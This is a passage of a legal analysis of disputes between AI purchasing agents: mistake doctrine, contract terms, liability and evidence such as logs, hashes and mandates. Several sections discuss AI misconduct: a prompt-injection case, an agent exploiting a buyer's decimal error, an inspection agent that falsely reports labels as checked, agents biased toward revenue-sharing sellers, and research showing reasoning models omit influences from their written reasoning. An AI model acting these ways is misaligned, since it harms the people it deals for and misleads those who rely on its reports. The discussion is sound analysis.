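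The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he was not. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions, which was opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake at all, because the programs had traded exactly as their designers intended and the customers' error was to assume the exchange would not break down. The trades were valid, so Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

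Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had already answered that question when B2C2 sent Quoine an email at 6.15 the next morning headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought that a court should be able to reverse such trades if no innocent third party had acquired the bitcoin in the meantime. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He added that the same thing could happen without any fault if a mouse ate through a cable.

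Calabresi's question supports the majority's result, because Quoine forgot the passwords, ran without a working alert and did not check whether a customer could afford a forced trade. But B2C2 received a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars, and Quoine would have had good reason to fix its systems even without a penalty that large.

### Why the reasoning doesn't suit AI models

When a deterministic program quotes a strange price, a court can trace it to a line of code and ask why somebody wrote it. If the supplier's AI agent quotes $225,000, nobody wrote a line of code setting that price, and the agent might quote $900 for the same request tomorrow.

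It is also hard to identify the programmer. The people who trained the model have never heard of the supplier. The agent provider's engineers built the software around the model, and one of the supplier's employees wrote the agent's instructions. None of them thought about this price. If the buyer had to prove what one of them knew, a company could escape the law of mistake altogether by trading through an AI agent. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted two commentators who had warned of a similar result for ordinary trading software.

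The majority left some room to adapt by also counting the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". A supplier's employee who noticed the strange order and let it proceed would therefore not be protected, but this doesn't help when nobody was monitoring the orders.

Another difference, which the case could not have raised, is that an AI agent may produce a written record of its reasoning. Suppose the supplier's log contains a note that the buyer has probably misplaced a decimal point and that the agent should accept quickly. If a human salesperson had thought this, the supplier could not hold the buyer to the deal. On the majority's approach, the note might not matter because no person had read it, and the supplier would be better off than if it had used a human salesperson.

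Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding a mind behind the software. It makes contracts less certain, but only where anyone would see at once that something had gone badly wrong. It therefore seems the better rule for AI agents. It is also close to article 8's test of what the other party should have known. Singapore's courts are free to adopt it, since the majority limited their rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge predicted that the law would develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

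### Deciding in advance who takes the risk

Companies can settle much of this by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* for this purpose, in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the Institute has not yet adopted.

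Under the basic term, each party bears the legal effects of what its own automated system does. The draft offers four options for unexpected outcomes. To see how they differ, suppose that both companies have joined a platform that uses these terms and the manufacturer had set its agent never to accept a no-refund term. The platform defines an unexpected outcome as any departure from the settings the user chose. An engineer discovers the problem some days after the purchase.

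| Option | Rule | Result for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user | It escapes the deal and does not have to give prompt notice |
| B | The user can promptly object to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and the two sides review it | It remains bound unless the supplier agrees to release it |
| C | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user, who must promptly give notice of rejecting it or accepting it | It escapes if it writes promptly, but the term does not specify what happens if it stays silent |
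| D | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user, but only if the user promptly gives notice of rejecting it | It escapes if it writes promptly and is bound if it does not |

Option A would let the manufacturer use the photographs for a month and raise the unexpected outcome only if the labels turned out badly. Option B gives the manufacturer almost nothing, because two companies can always agree to cancel a deal, and a supplier that already holds $90,000 has little reason to agree. Option D is the best of the four because it lets the manufacturer out of the deal but requires it to check its agent's purchases soon after they happen. The parties should specify a number of days, since the draft does not define "prompt".

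The choice of definition matters even more than the choice of option. The draft contains two alternatives to the definition used here. The first covers only actions outside the limits or purposes written into the contract. If the platform's rules don't mention refunds, buying photographs on no-refund terms is within those limits, and the manufacturer is bound under options A, C and D. The second covers actions the parties could not reasonably expect. The manufacturer would probably lose under that one too, because no-refund terms are common.

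The definition based on the user's own settings favours buyers because, unlike article 8, it releases a principal even if the other side could not have known that anything was wrong. The supplier cannot read the manufacturer's settings, so it would take on a risk it can neither see nor control. A sensible supplier would refuse that definition, or ask that the agents disclose their limits to each other before dealing.

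### An American rule for human error

If American law governs the deal, section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) also covers errors. Arizona's version, the Arizona State Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The usual example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website that has no confirmation page. The shopper must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods.

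In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood apply this rule to mistakes by the shopper's own AI agent. They give the example of an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to catch the error, and that no contract term can take this right away. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section similarly.

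This reading stretches the wording of section 10, because the software made the error, not an individual, and the agent was the buyer's own rather than another person's. Treating a consumer's shopping assistant as the electronic agent of the company that provides it might answer the second objection, but the merchant would then lose the sale because a different company left out a confirmation button. The argument is even weaker when two businesses' agents trade with each other, because no individual dealt with an agent. The manufacturer could not rely on this part of section 10.

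Another part of the section can apply between two pieces of software. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, and one party skips a step that would have caught the error, the party that followed the procedure can avoid the result. For example, the companies might agree that each agent must compare a price with recent sales before confirming an order. If the supplier's agent skipped the check and accepted $225,000, the manufacturer might be able to avoid the order. However, the rule covers errors that occur in a transmission between the parties, so it applies more clearly to a garbled number than to an agent's bad decision.

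Otherwise, the manufacturer would need the ordinary American law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood explain, it would have to show that it was mistaken about a basic assumption, that the mistake had a material effect that harmed it, and that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It would also have to show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people accept the risk of errors just by using an AI agent. It would be reasonable to hold that a business accepts the risk of ordinary bad bargains, such as a no-refund term, but not the risk of paying 250 times the market price to a seller who should have noticed.

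### An agent that obeys planted text

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the law professor Christoph Busch's warning that planted text (prompt injection) could make agents buy things against their users' instructions. Suppose the manufacturer wanted the $40 trial batch, but planted text leads its agent to buy the $90,000 collection.

If the supplier planted the text, it committed fraud and cannot claim to have believed that the manufacturer wanted the full collection. The case is harder if a stranger hid the text in a customer review on the supplier's website. According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 covers outside interference, but an order for the full collection looks normal, so an innocent supplier would have no reason to doubt it. The manufacturer would have to keep to the deal and pursue the stranger, whom it will probably never find.

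The manufacturer could have prevented this loss most cheaply, by requiring a person to approve any purchase above $1,000. That would have worked even if nobody understood the attack, which is a good reason to leave a large loss with the principal. For small purchases, human approval costs more than it saves, and the agent provider is better placed to prevent the loss. Models differ greatly in how well they resist such attacks, as Bansal and colleagues found, and a customer can't easily test for this before choosing an agent.

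The supplier also controls its own website and could screen reviews for planted instructions. A platform could reasonably put the loss on whoever controlled the page where the instructions appeared, at least if the buyer's agent met an agreed standard of resistance to such attacks. Without such a rule, a seller has little reason to remove instructions that bring in orders.

### An agent that hires another agent

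Before paying $90,000, the German manufacturer's agent might hire an inspection agent from a third company to check a sample of the labels. Suppose the inspection agent reports, without opening the images, that 99% of the labels are correct, and the manufacturer's agent then buys the collection.

The manufacturer still owes the supplier the price, because the supplier had nothing to do with the inspection. The manufacturer can complain to the supplier about the labels and claim against the inspection company for the false report. But the check may have cost only thirty cents, and few companies would accept responsibility for a $30,000 loss at that price. The inspection company's terms would probably limit its liability, and only the manufacturer's agent would have read them.

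Under the American law of agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so a principal with a human agent has one more party to sue. An AI agent cannot be responsible to anyone, so the manufacturer has to claim directly against the inspection company. If the chain of delegation is longer, the manufacturer may have to trace several companies in different countries, and one of them might be known only by a cryptocurrency address.

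Instructions can also get lost when an agent delegates. If the purchasing agent hands the purchase to a buying agent and summarises the task, it may leave out the rule against no-refund terms. A buying agent that accepted such terms would then have followed its instructions. The manufacturer's side should bear this loss, because only the manufacturer and its provider could have made the purchasing agent pass on the full mandate. The manufacturer could also limit its agent to approved services, and bar it from hiring any service whose liability is far smaller than the value of the purchase that depends on it.

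### One provider on both sides

If the manufacturer and the supplier both use agents from the same provider, that does not make the provider a party to their contract. When two parties use one system, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner would attribute to each party only the kinds of action it would itself take, so offers to buy would be attributed to the manufacturer and promises about the goods to the supplier.

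A shared provider does make some errors harder to catch. If an update leads the provider's model to read a price per hundred images as a price per image, both agents will make the same error and agree on a total 100 times too high. Their logs will match, although neither company meant that price. The manufacturer should be able to escape under article 8 where it applies, since the supplier ought to know its own prices. In *Quoine*, by contrast, the argument that both sides had made the same mistake failed because B2C2 had priced its orders deliberately.

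The provider could have prevented this loss far more easily than either customer. It could test an update before release, and it might notice that thousands of orders had suddenly become 100 times larger. But because one faulty update can affect thousands of deals at once, the provider also has a strong reason to limit what it owes each customer.

### Claims against the agent provider

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several companies' purchasing agents agree on the maximum price they will pay suppliers. A company that used one of these agents could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI provider over who should have prevented the agreement. The manufacturer could have a similar dispute with its own provider after a bad purchase.

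The contract between the manufacturer and its provider is the obvious basis for a claim, but the provider usually wrote it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers manage their risk partly by disclaiming responsibility for users' purchases, but a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable and therefore unenforceable. Software contracts between businesses also often cap damages, for instance at one year's fees. If the manufacturer pays its provider $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, which would cover the $300 claim but leave $27,600 of the $30,000 claim unpaid.

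German law could weaken such a cap. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, and they generally refuse to enforce a term that excludes liability for gross negligence or makes the contract's essential duties meaningless. But the provider may have chosen another country's law in its terms. The manufacturer would also have to show that the provider broke a promise, and a bad purchase alone would not show that if the provider promised only a capable purchasing agent.

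The agent provider may rent its model from another company. Stern and Greenwood found that many model companies shift a lot of liability onto agent providers, including uncapped liability for certain claims. Contrary to Calabresi's test, a small agent provider could then owe more than it can pay, while the company best able to correct the model's behaviour owes little.

Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, wants to adapt duties such as loyalty to cover the developers of AI agents. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, she calls these developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after a customer has started to use it, in ways the customer can't see. She argues that they do not fit any existing category in agency law.

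Her argument is strongest where the provider has a conflict of interest. A developer can configure a shopping agent to favour sellers that share revenue with it. If the German agent chose the Singapore supplier for that reason, the manufacturer should have a claim even though the agent worked as designed. A duty of loyalty helps much less with honest errors, because a loyal agent can still misread a price. It is also hard to apply when the same provider serves both sides. A human agent normally needs both principals' informed consent to act for both buyer and seller in a deal, and a large provider would routinely need it.

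Product liability law might offer another route. The Regulatory Review also describes a proposal by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and an injured person need not prove the producer was at fault.

But the directive will not help the manufacturer. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, so even a consumer whose agent paid too much could not claim under it.

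The directive does not affect contract claims. For a German business, these will usually be the only realistic claims against a provider, because German tort law does not generally compensate financial loss caused by negligence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. That directive would probably have made little difference here, because it was meant to help prove claims that national law already allowed.

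## What evidence shows what the agents agreed and did?

Whoever brings a claim has to prove who acted, with what authority, on what terms, and what the seller delivered. When people make a deal, they create much of this proof without planning to, through emails, signed orders and memories of phone calls. Two agents can complete a purchase in seconds and leave little record of it except the payment. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, imagines a company whose agent buys training data from a supplier in India. Half the files turn out to be corrupted, and the company's only evidence is a record of the payment.

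The German manufacturer can do better than this if its software and the supplier's kept the right records.

| What the manufacturer must prove | Best record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent made the sale | A digital signature and an identity credential | Which company stands behind the key, and whether someone tricked the agent |
| Its own agent could not accept a no-refund term | A signed mandate, dated before the sale | Anything the mandate does not mention |
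| Which terms applied | The full messages, plus a terms document with a matching hash | Which one prevails if they conflict |
| What the supplier delivered | A hash of the files, taken at download | Whether the labels are right |

The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* has a similar list for disputes between agents: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what they agreed, and what authority they had. The list omits delivery, although the manufacturer's main complaint is the wrong labels.

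### How software detects a changed term

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too. Real hash functions are too long to work by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and ignore spaces. Start at 0 and, for each letter in turn, apply

new total = remainder of (31 × old total + letter) ÷ 997.

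The phrase "refunds ok" comes out as 587, and "refunds no" as 560. Anyone who wrote down 587 on the day of the sale can tell that "refunds no" is not the phrase they saw.

A chained log goes a step further by starting each line from the code of the line before it, instead of from 0.

| Log as written | Code | Log after someone changes the first line | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| refunds ok | 587 | refunds no | 560 |
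| buyer pays | 884 | buyer pays | 88 |
| files sent | 414 | files sent | 247 |

The change in the first line alters every later code, even though the later lines still read the same. The manufacturer can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log even if it kept only the last code, 414.

But a supplier that controls the log can rewrite the first line and recompute the whole chain, which makes the new log consistent. The change can be detected only by comparing the new log with a copy of 414 that the supplier can't alter, so exchanging codes matters more than how sophisticated either side's log is.

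The toy example has only 997 possible codes, so a forger could soon find a different phrase that gives 587. SHA-256, the function most of these systems use, gives a 64-character code, and nobody has publicly produced two files with the same one. It also can't be reversed, so a company that kept the hash but lost the terms cannot recover them from it.

The parties need digital signatures to show who approved a file, because a hash does not show this. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with the hash of a message to make the signature, and anybody with the public key can check it. If the key stayed secret and the method is sound, the signature shows that this key signed this exact message. It doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted to send it, because a thief with the key can also produce a valid signature, as can an agent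 that follows instructions planted in text it reads.

### Signed mandates

The best-known format for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. If a person is present to approve the purchase, AP2 uses a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If the agent will buy alone, the principal signs an intent mandate in advance. In Google's first published version, the intent mandate contains a description of the task in ordinary language, an expiry time, and optional lists of permitted sellers and products.

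It also has an optional field that requires the items to be refundable. For the German purchase, this field could settle the argument about authority. If the manufacturer had switched it on and the mandate had reached the selling agent, the supplier could hardly claim to believe that the buyer accepted "sales are final". But the field is off by default, so a manufacturer that never thought about refunds would have signed a mandate that allows the non-refundable purchase, and the record would help the supplier.

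Mastercard introduced a related format, Verifiable Intent, with Google in March 2026. It links three records: a credential that identifies the cardholder, the limits the cardholder signed, and the purchase the agent then made. Selective disclosure lets a merchant check the order details and a bank check the payment details without either seeing everything. The format addresses the problem, described in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) after a banking conference in November, that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The drawback is that whoever decides the dispute has to collect the pieces from several companies.

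No mandate covers every detail, and in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* the law firm Goodwin expects most controversy to concern details the instructions leave out. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Similarly, PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes within it.

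Goodwin also advises that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough, because the record must show what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. That is good advice for consumers, but for a company the date may matter most. A manufacturer that regrets a purchase could sign a stricter mandate the next day and claim it had been in force all along. A mandate is therefore much better evidence if someone outside the company received it, or at least its hash, before the purchase.

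### Credentials that identify an agent

Several systems let an agent prove its identity to other software. OAuth 2.1 gives it a token that permits certain actions for a limited time. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other programs can check. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists a company's agents in the same kind of directory as its staff, so an administrator can see and remove them.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that all of these can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. In the example, a token might show that the manufacturer's systems allowed the agent to use the payment tool, but an engineer with no power to commit the company to a $90,000 purchase could have issued that token.

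Blycha and colleagues propose filling the gap with a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the identification codes that companies use in financial reporting, already runs a narrower system. Its digital credentials link a signing key to a verified company and to a person's role there. If an agent's key traced back to such a credential, a foreign buyer would know whom to sue, which is more useful in a cross-border case than knowing the name of the software.

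### The Legal Context Protocol

Mandates and credentials mostly leave out the seller's terms. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched an open standard for recording them, the Legal Context Protocol (LCP). It requires very little. A seller puts a small file at a fixed place on its website, and the file gives the address of its terms. Everything else is optional, and Four Pillars sets out four levels:

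- At the first, an agent can find the terms but cannot tell whether they later changed.
- At the second, the seller publishes a SHA-256 hash of them.
- At the third, the buyer's side signs the terms.
- At the fourth, the file links to services such as escrow or dispute resolution, and can carry the hash of an arbitration clause.

At the second level, the Singapore server in the German purchase would request payment and send the hash of its terms with the price. The German agent downloads the terms, computes their hash itself and compares it with the one it received. If the hashes differ, the agent should stop. If they match, it saves a copy of the terms and pays, and the receipt repeats the hash. If the supplier later claims that stricter terms applied, anyone can hash the manufacturer's copy and compare the result with the hash recorded with the payment.

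Because the check comes just before payment, it catches changes the seller makes to its terms after the agent first reads them. But sellers must serve the terms byte-for-byte the same every time, so a page that inserts today's date would fail.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states the limit of this approach: "It does not make an agreement enforceable". A hash can show that the terms contained a no-refund clause, but the rules of contract, agency and mistake still determine whether the clause binds the manufacturer. Separate proposals, such as the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, cover what happens once a dispute begins.

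Another gap in this case is that the selling agent said "sales are final" in the chat, not in the terms document. If the document allows refunds within 14 days, the LCP record would support the manufacturer and the chat log would support the supplier. A clause stating that the document is the whole agreement would probably settle which terms apply, so sellers that let their agents negotiate should either include that clause or have the agents write the result into a new document before hashing it.

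Both sponsors stand to gain from the adoption of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP). The American Arbitration Association provides arbitration, and LCP gives every seller a place to name an arbitration provider. Integra Ledger builds on blockchains, which LCP does not require but which suit its upper levels. The sponsors' comparison in Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* is generous to LCP, crediting it with ten of thirteen capabilities, including escrow and dispute resolution. Yet Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, the page of the standard that covers those two, is only advisory and describes links to services that others would have to run. The comparison also gives AP2 no credit for cryptographic proof of consent, although users sign AP2's mandates.

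There is little evidence of adoption. Google, IBM and the payment company Circle are among the founding contributors, but neither the launch statement nor Four Pillars' review gives a number of sellers using the standard or a dispute it helped settle. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run some of the most important payment protocols for agents, were not founding contributors. The Four Pillars review discloses its author's possible financial interest in related tokens, but still gives good reasons for doubt. Nobody has to comply, sellers pay now for a benefit that arrives only in a rare dispute, and the payment protocols could add a hash of the terms themselves. That last outcome would be fine for the manufacturer, which needs the hash but not a particular standard.

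### What a complete log cannot settle

Even if every message survives and both sides hold matching hashes, someone still has to inspect the labels. The records do make the inspection easier. If the receipt includes a hash of the files, the supplier cannot claim that the manufacturer damaged the labels itself, since an expert can check that the files on her screen are the ones the supplier sent. She doesn't have to look at all of them either. If the collection contains 100,000 images and she finds a third mislabelled in a random sample of 200, the usual 95% margin of error is

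1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667/200) ≈ 0.065,

so the true share is probably between 27% and 40%. Disproving the selling agent's promise of 99% accuracy takes even less work. If it were true, the chance of finding ten wrong ones among 30 random images would be below one in a trillion. Even the $900 set would justify looking at 30 photographs.

This assumes that people agree on what counts as wrong. A contract can settle that by including a labelling guide or a few dozen images with agreed answers. Without either, the expert has to work out what a competent supplier in the trade would have done.

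### Whoever keeps the log can change it

In a notorious series of cases, Britain's Post Office relied on computer records that its own side controlled to prosecute people who ran its branches. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing from their tills. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years. When 555 claimants sued, they obtained a log of Horizon's known errors that the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019 the High Court found that the older version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

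The subpostmasters had no records of their own to compare with Horizon's. Two companies trading through agents can each keep a record, and if the records match, neither company can easily invent anything. If they conflict, a third copy becomes useful, and the payment company could keep it. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction and preserve records and transaction details. A time-stamping service or a blockchain can store the hash without receiving the terms.

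The agent provider often holds the fullest record, including its own instructions to the model, which its customers may never see. Relying on that record is less comfortable, though, because if the manufacturer blames the provider for the purchase, the provider holds the best evidence against itself.

### Can anyone run the agent again?

With an older program, an expert could settle some disputes by running it again on the same data and getting the same result. An AI model may produce different results from the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the setting for random variation at zero, and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but then 992 gave his birthplace as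 Queens and eight as New York City. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently from moment to moment, which slightly changed the order of the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Exact replay is possible only if someone planned for it and the model still exists. Providers regularly withdraw old models, but Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps replay possible in principle but gives outside litigants no right to use the weights. The agent also read web pages and search results that may have changed since, so a useful log must record what the agent saw as well as what it wrote.

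An inexact rerun can still be good evidence if an expert repeats it many times. Suppose she gives the German agent the same task and messages 1,000 times, and it accepts the no-refund term in 400 runs. That makes it difficult for the manufacturer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent accepting the term, though it doesn't prove why the agent did so in the original transaction. The manufacturer's argument would be much stronger if the agent accepted the term in only two of the 1,000 runs.

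### An agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this record may not tell a judge everything that influenced them. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

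The two models are old now, and newer ones may disclose more in their written reasoning. The test was also easy to answer without much written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning reveals far more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. That is probably true of working out a complicated bid, but probably not of picking the first offer and then giving a respectable reason for it.

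The experiment found that models left things out, which suggests that a court should give more weight to what an agent's reasoning includes than to what it omits. If the supplier's agent wrote that the buyer had probably misplaced a decimal point, that is strong evidence that the agent noticed the mistake, but the absence of such a remark proves little. Similarly, a log full of sensible comments about quality would not clear a provider that had set up its shopping agent to favour certain sellers. A better test would be to swap the sellers' names and run the agent again.

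The record of an agent's reasoning may also be less complete than the parties expect. Several providers give customers only a summary and keep the original, so a party that wants the full text may have to get it from a company outside the dispute.

### What American courts require

An American federal court first asks whether a record is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party show this by describing a process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has also let a qualified person certify in writing that copied data is authentic, usually because the copy's hash matches the original's. Nobody then has to testify about the copy's authenticity unless the other side raises a real objection.

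Proposed Rule 707 addresses a different problem, AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. The first published version, as quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require such "machine-generated evidence" to meet the reliability standards for expert witnesses even if no expert presents it. An AI system's report that a third of the labels are wrong would fall under the rule. The message "sales are final" would not, because the supplier's opponent would be offering it to show what the agent sent, not as anyone's opinion.

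The rule is not in force, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided on 7 May not to advance it for now. Some public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Critics also worried that it would encourage people to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

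The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but it would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require fair notice to the other side. Under that draft, the manufacturer would save no money by having an AI system check the labels for a trial, because it would have to pay an expert on the system. A person who knows about gears could look at 200 photographs instead.

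Another draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a plausible log of a negotiation that never took place. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a party alleging AI fabrication would first have to support the allegation with evidence, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. Today, the other side needs only enough evidence that a jury could find the item authentic.

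The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), Bloomberg Law calculated in May that the federal Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. State courts can move faster, and Utah's Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

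### The English presumption after the Post Office cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors had to satisfy a technical test before they could use computer evidence. The presumption replaced that test after the Law Commission recommended repealing it. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not operating properly.

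The government asked for views on reform in January 2025 but did not accept that the presumption had caused the disaster. The Ministry of Justice, as the computing institute BCS quotes it, blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". This is partly right, because the presumption gives way to contrary evidence, and the Post Office withheld that evidence. But a rule that requires the accused to produce proof from inside someone else's computer makes such concealment easier to get away with.

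In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti sought to abolish the presumption. The justice minister, Alison Levitt, replied that some 90% of criminal cases rely on computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial, and that proving every device reliable could bring the system to a standstill. She preferred to invite the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to require more disclosure where such evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, so the presumption stayed in place. New rules are not certain, because the committee is independent and Keir Starmer's government, which opened the review, has since left office.

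Even if they come, they will cover only criminal trials. Levitt accepted that civil cases need attention but promised only to discuss them. In a commercial claim before an English court, the supplier could therefore still start from the presumption that its system recorded the sale correctly.

The presumption is weakest with an AI agent. A court can reasonably presume that a database stored the message it received, but that does not justify the much bigger presumption that a language model correctly summarised a negotiation. The presumption can help if the supplier's log contains the original messages, but if the log contains only the agent's own account of what the two sides agreed, the manufacturer should be able to object that models are known to produce false statements.

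### Signatures under EU law

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, adopted in 2014 and amended in 2024, is in force and would matter if the case came before a German court. Article 25 prevents a court from rejecting an electronic signature as evidence just because it is electronic. Only a "qualified" signature, which requires an approved provider and device, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so a company uses an electronic seal instead of a signature. Seals suit agents because software can apply them without anyone present. A qualified seal carries a presumption that the data are intact and came from the named company. A qualified time stamp carries a similar presumption that the date is correct, which would counter any suspicion that the manufacturer wrote its mandate afterwards.

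The 2024 amendments extended this approach to electronic ledgers, so courts must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right order. An ordinary public blockchain doesn't qualify just because it is hard to alter. Its records are still admissible, but the party relying on them has to explain why the court should trust them. The Singapore supplier faces much the same burden, because a signature from a provider outside the EU's scheme doesn't normally count as qualified. Legal Context Protocol notes that the amendments also require every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. This should make qualified signatures more common, at least among people.

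### Arbitrators have more freedom

An arbitrator is not usually bound by a court's rules of evidence. The International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration, last revised in 2020, apply if the parties adopt them, and tribunals often use them as guidance even when the parties haven't. Article 9 leaves the admissibility and weight of evidence to the tribunal, so an arbitrator could accept an agent's log, an inconclusive rerun or an AI report on the labels, and weigh each one.

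The more important difference is in disclosure, each side's duty to hand over documents that may hurt its case. American courts allow broad requests. German courts can order a party to produce a particular document but do not let the other side go looking for useful ones. The IBA Rules are in between. They allow a request for a specific document or a narrow category if it is relevant to the case and material to its outcome.

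A request for "all AI data" would fail that test. The manufacturer should ask instead for the selling agent's instructions on 3 March, its messages with the German agent, and the name and version of its model. Some of this material will be commercially sensitive, because a seller's instructions may contain its lowest acceptable price. A tribunal can let a neutral expert read the sensitive material and report only on the disputed point.

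### Who should have to prove what

Ordinarily, each side has to prove the facts it relies on. This rule works quite well for the German purchase. The supplier relies on the no-refund term, so it has to show that its agent sent the term before the manufacturer paid. The manufacturer relies on a limit to its agent's authority, so it has to produce the mandate. It also has to prove the defects, as buyers normally must once they have accepted delivery.

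The rule works badly when the other side's software holds the evidence. Jo Hamilton, a wrongly convicted subpostmaster, told Computer Weekly that prosecutors should have to show the computer worked, rather than defendants having to show it didn't. Her argument is strongest in criminal trials, where a person may go to prison. In commercial cases, requiring parties to prove every system reliable from the start would be expensive, and companies would use the requirement to delay payment.

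A rule that shifts the burden partway avoids both problems. Levitt described one in the Lords debate, under which the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working once a defendant raises a real issue about it. Draft Rule 901(c) has the same structure. In a dispute between agents, the challenger would have to point to something specific, such as a hash that doesn't match, a gap in the log, or a message missing from the other side's copy. The company that runs the system would then have to explain it. A general claim that AI models are unreliable would not be enough, because it would open every log to challenge.

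### When the logs are missing

An agent that handles thousands of small purchases can generate a lot of text, so a company may delete its logs after 30 days to save money. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party carelessly loses electronic records that it had a duty to preserve, the court can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if it intended to deprive the other side of them.

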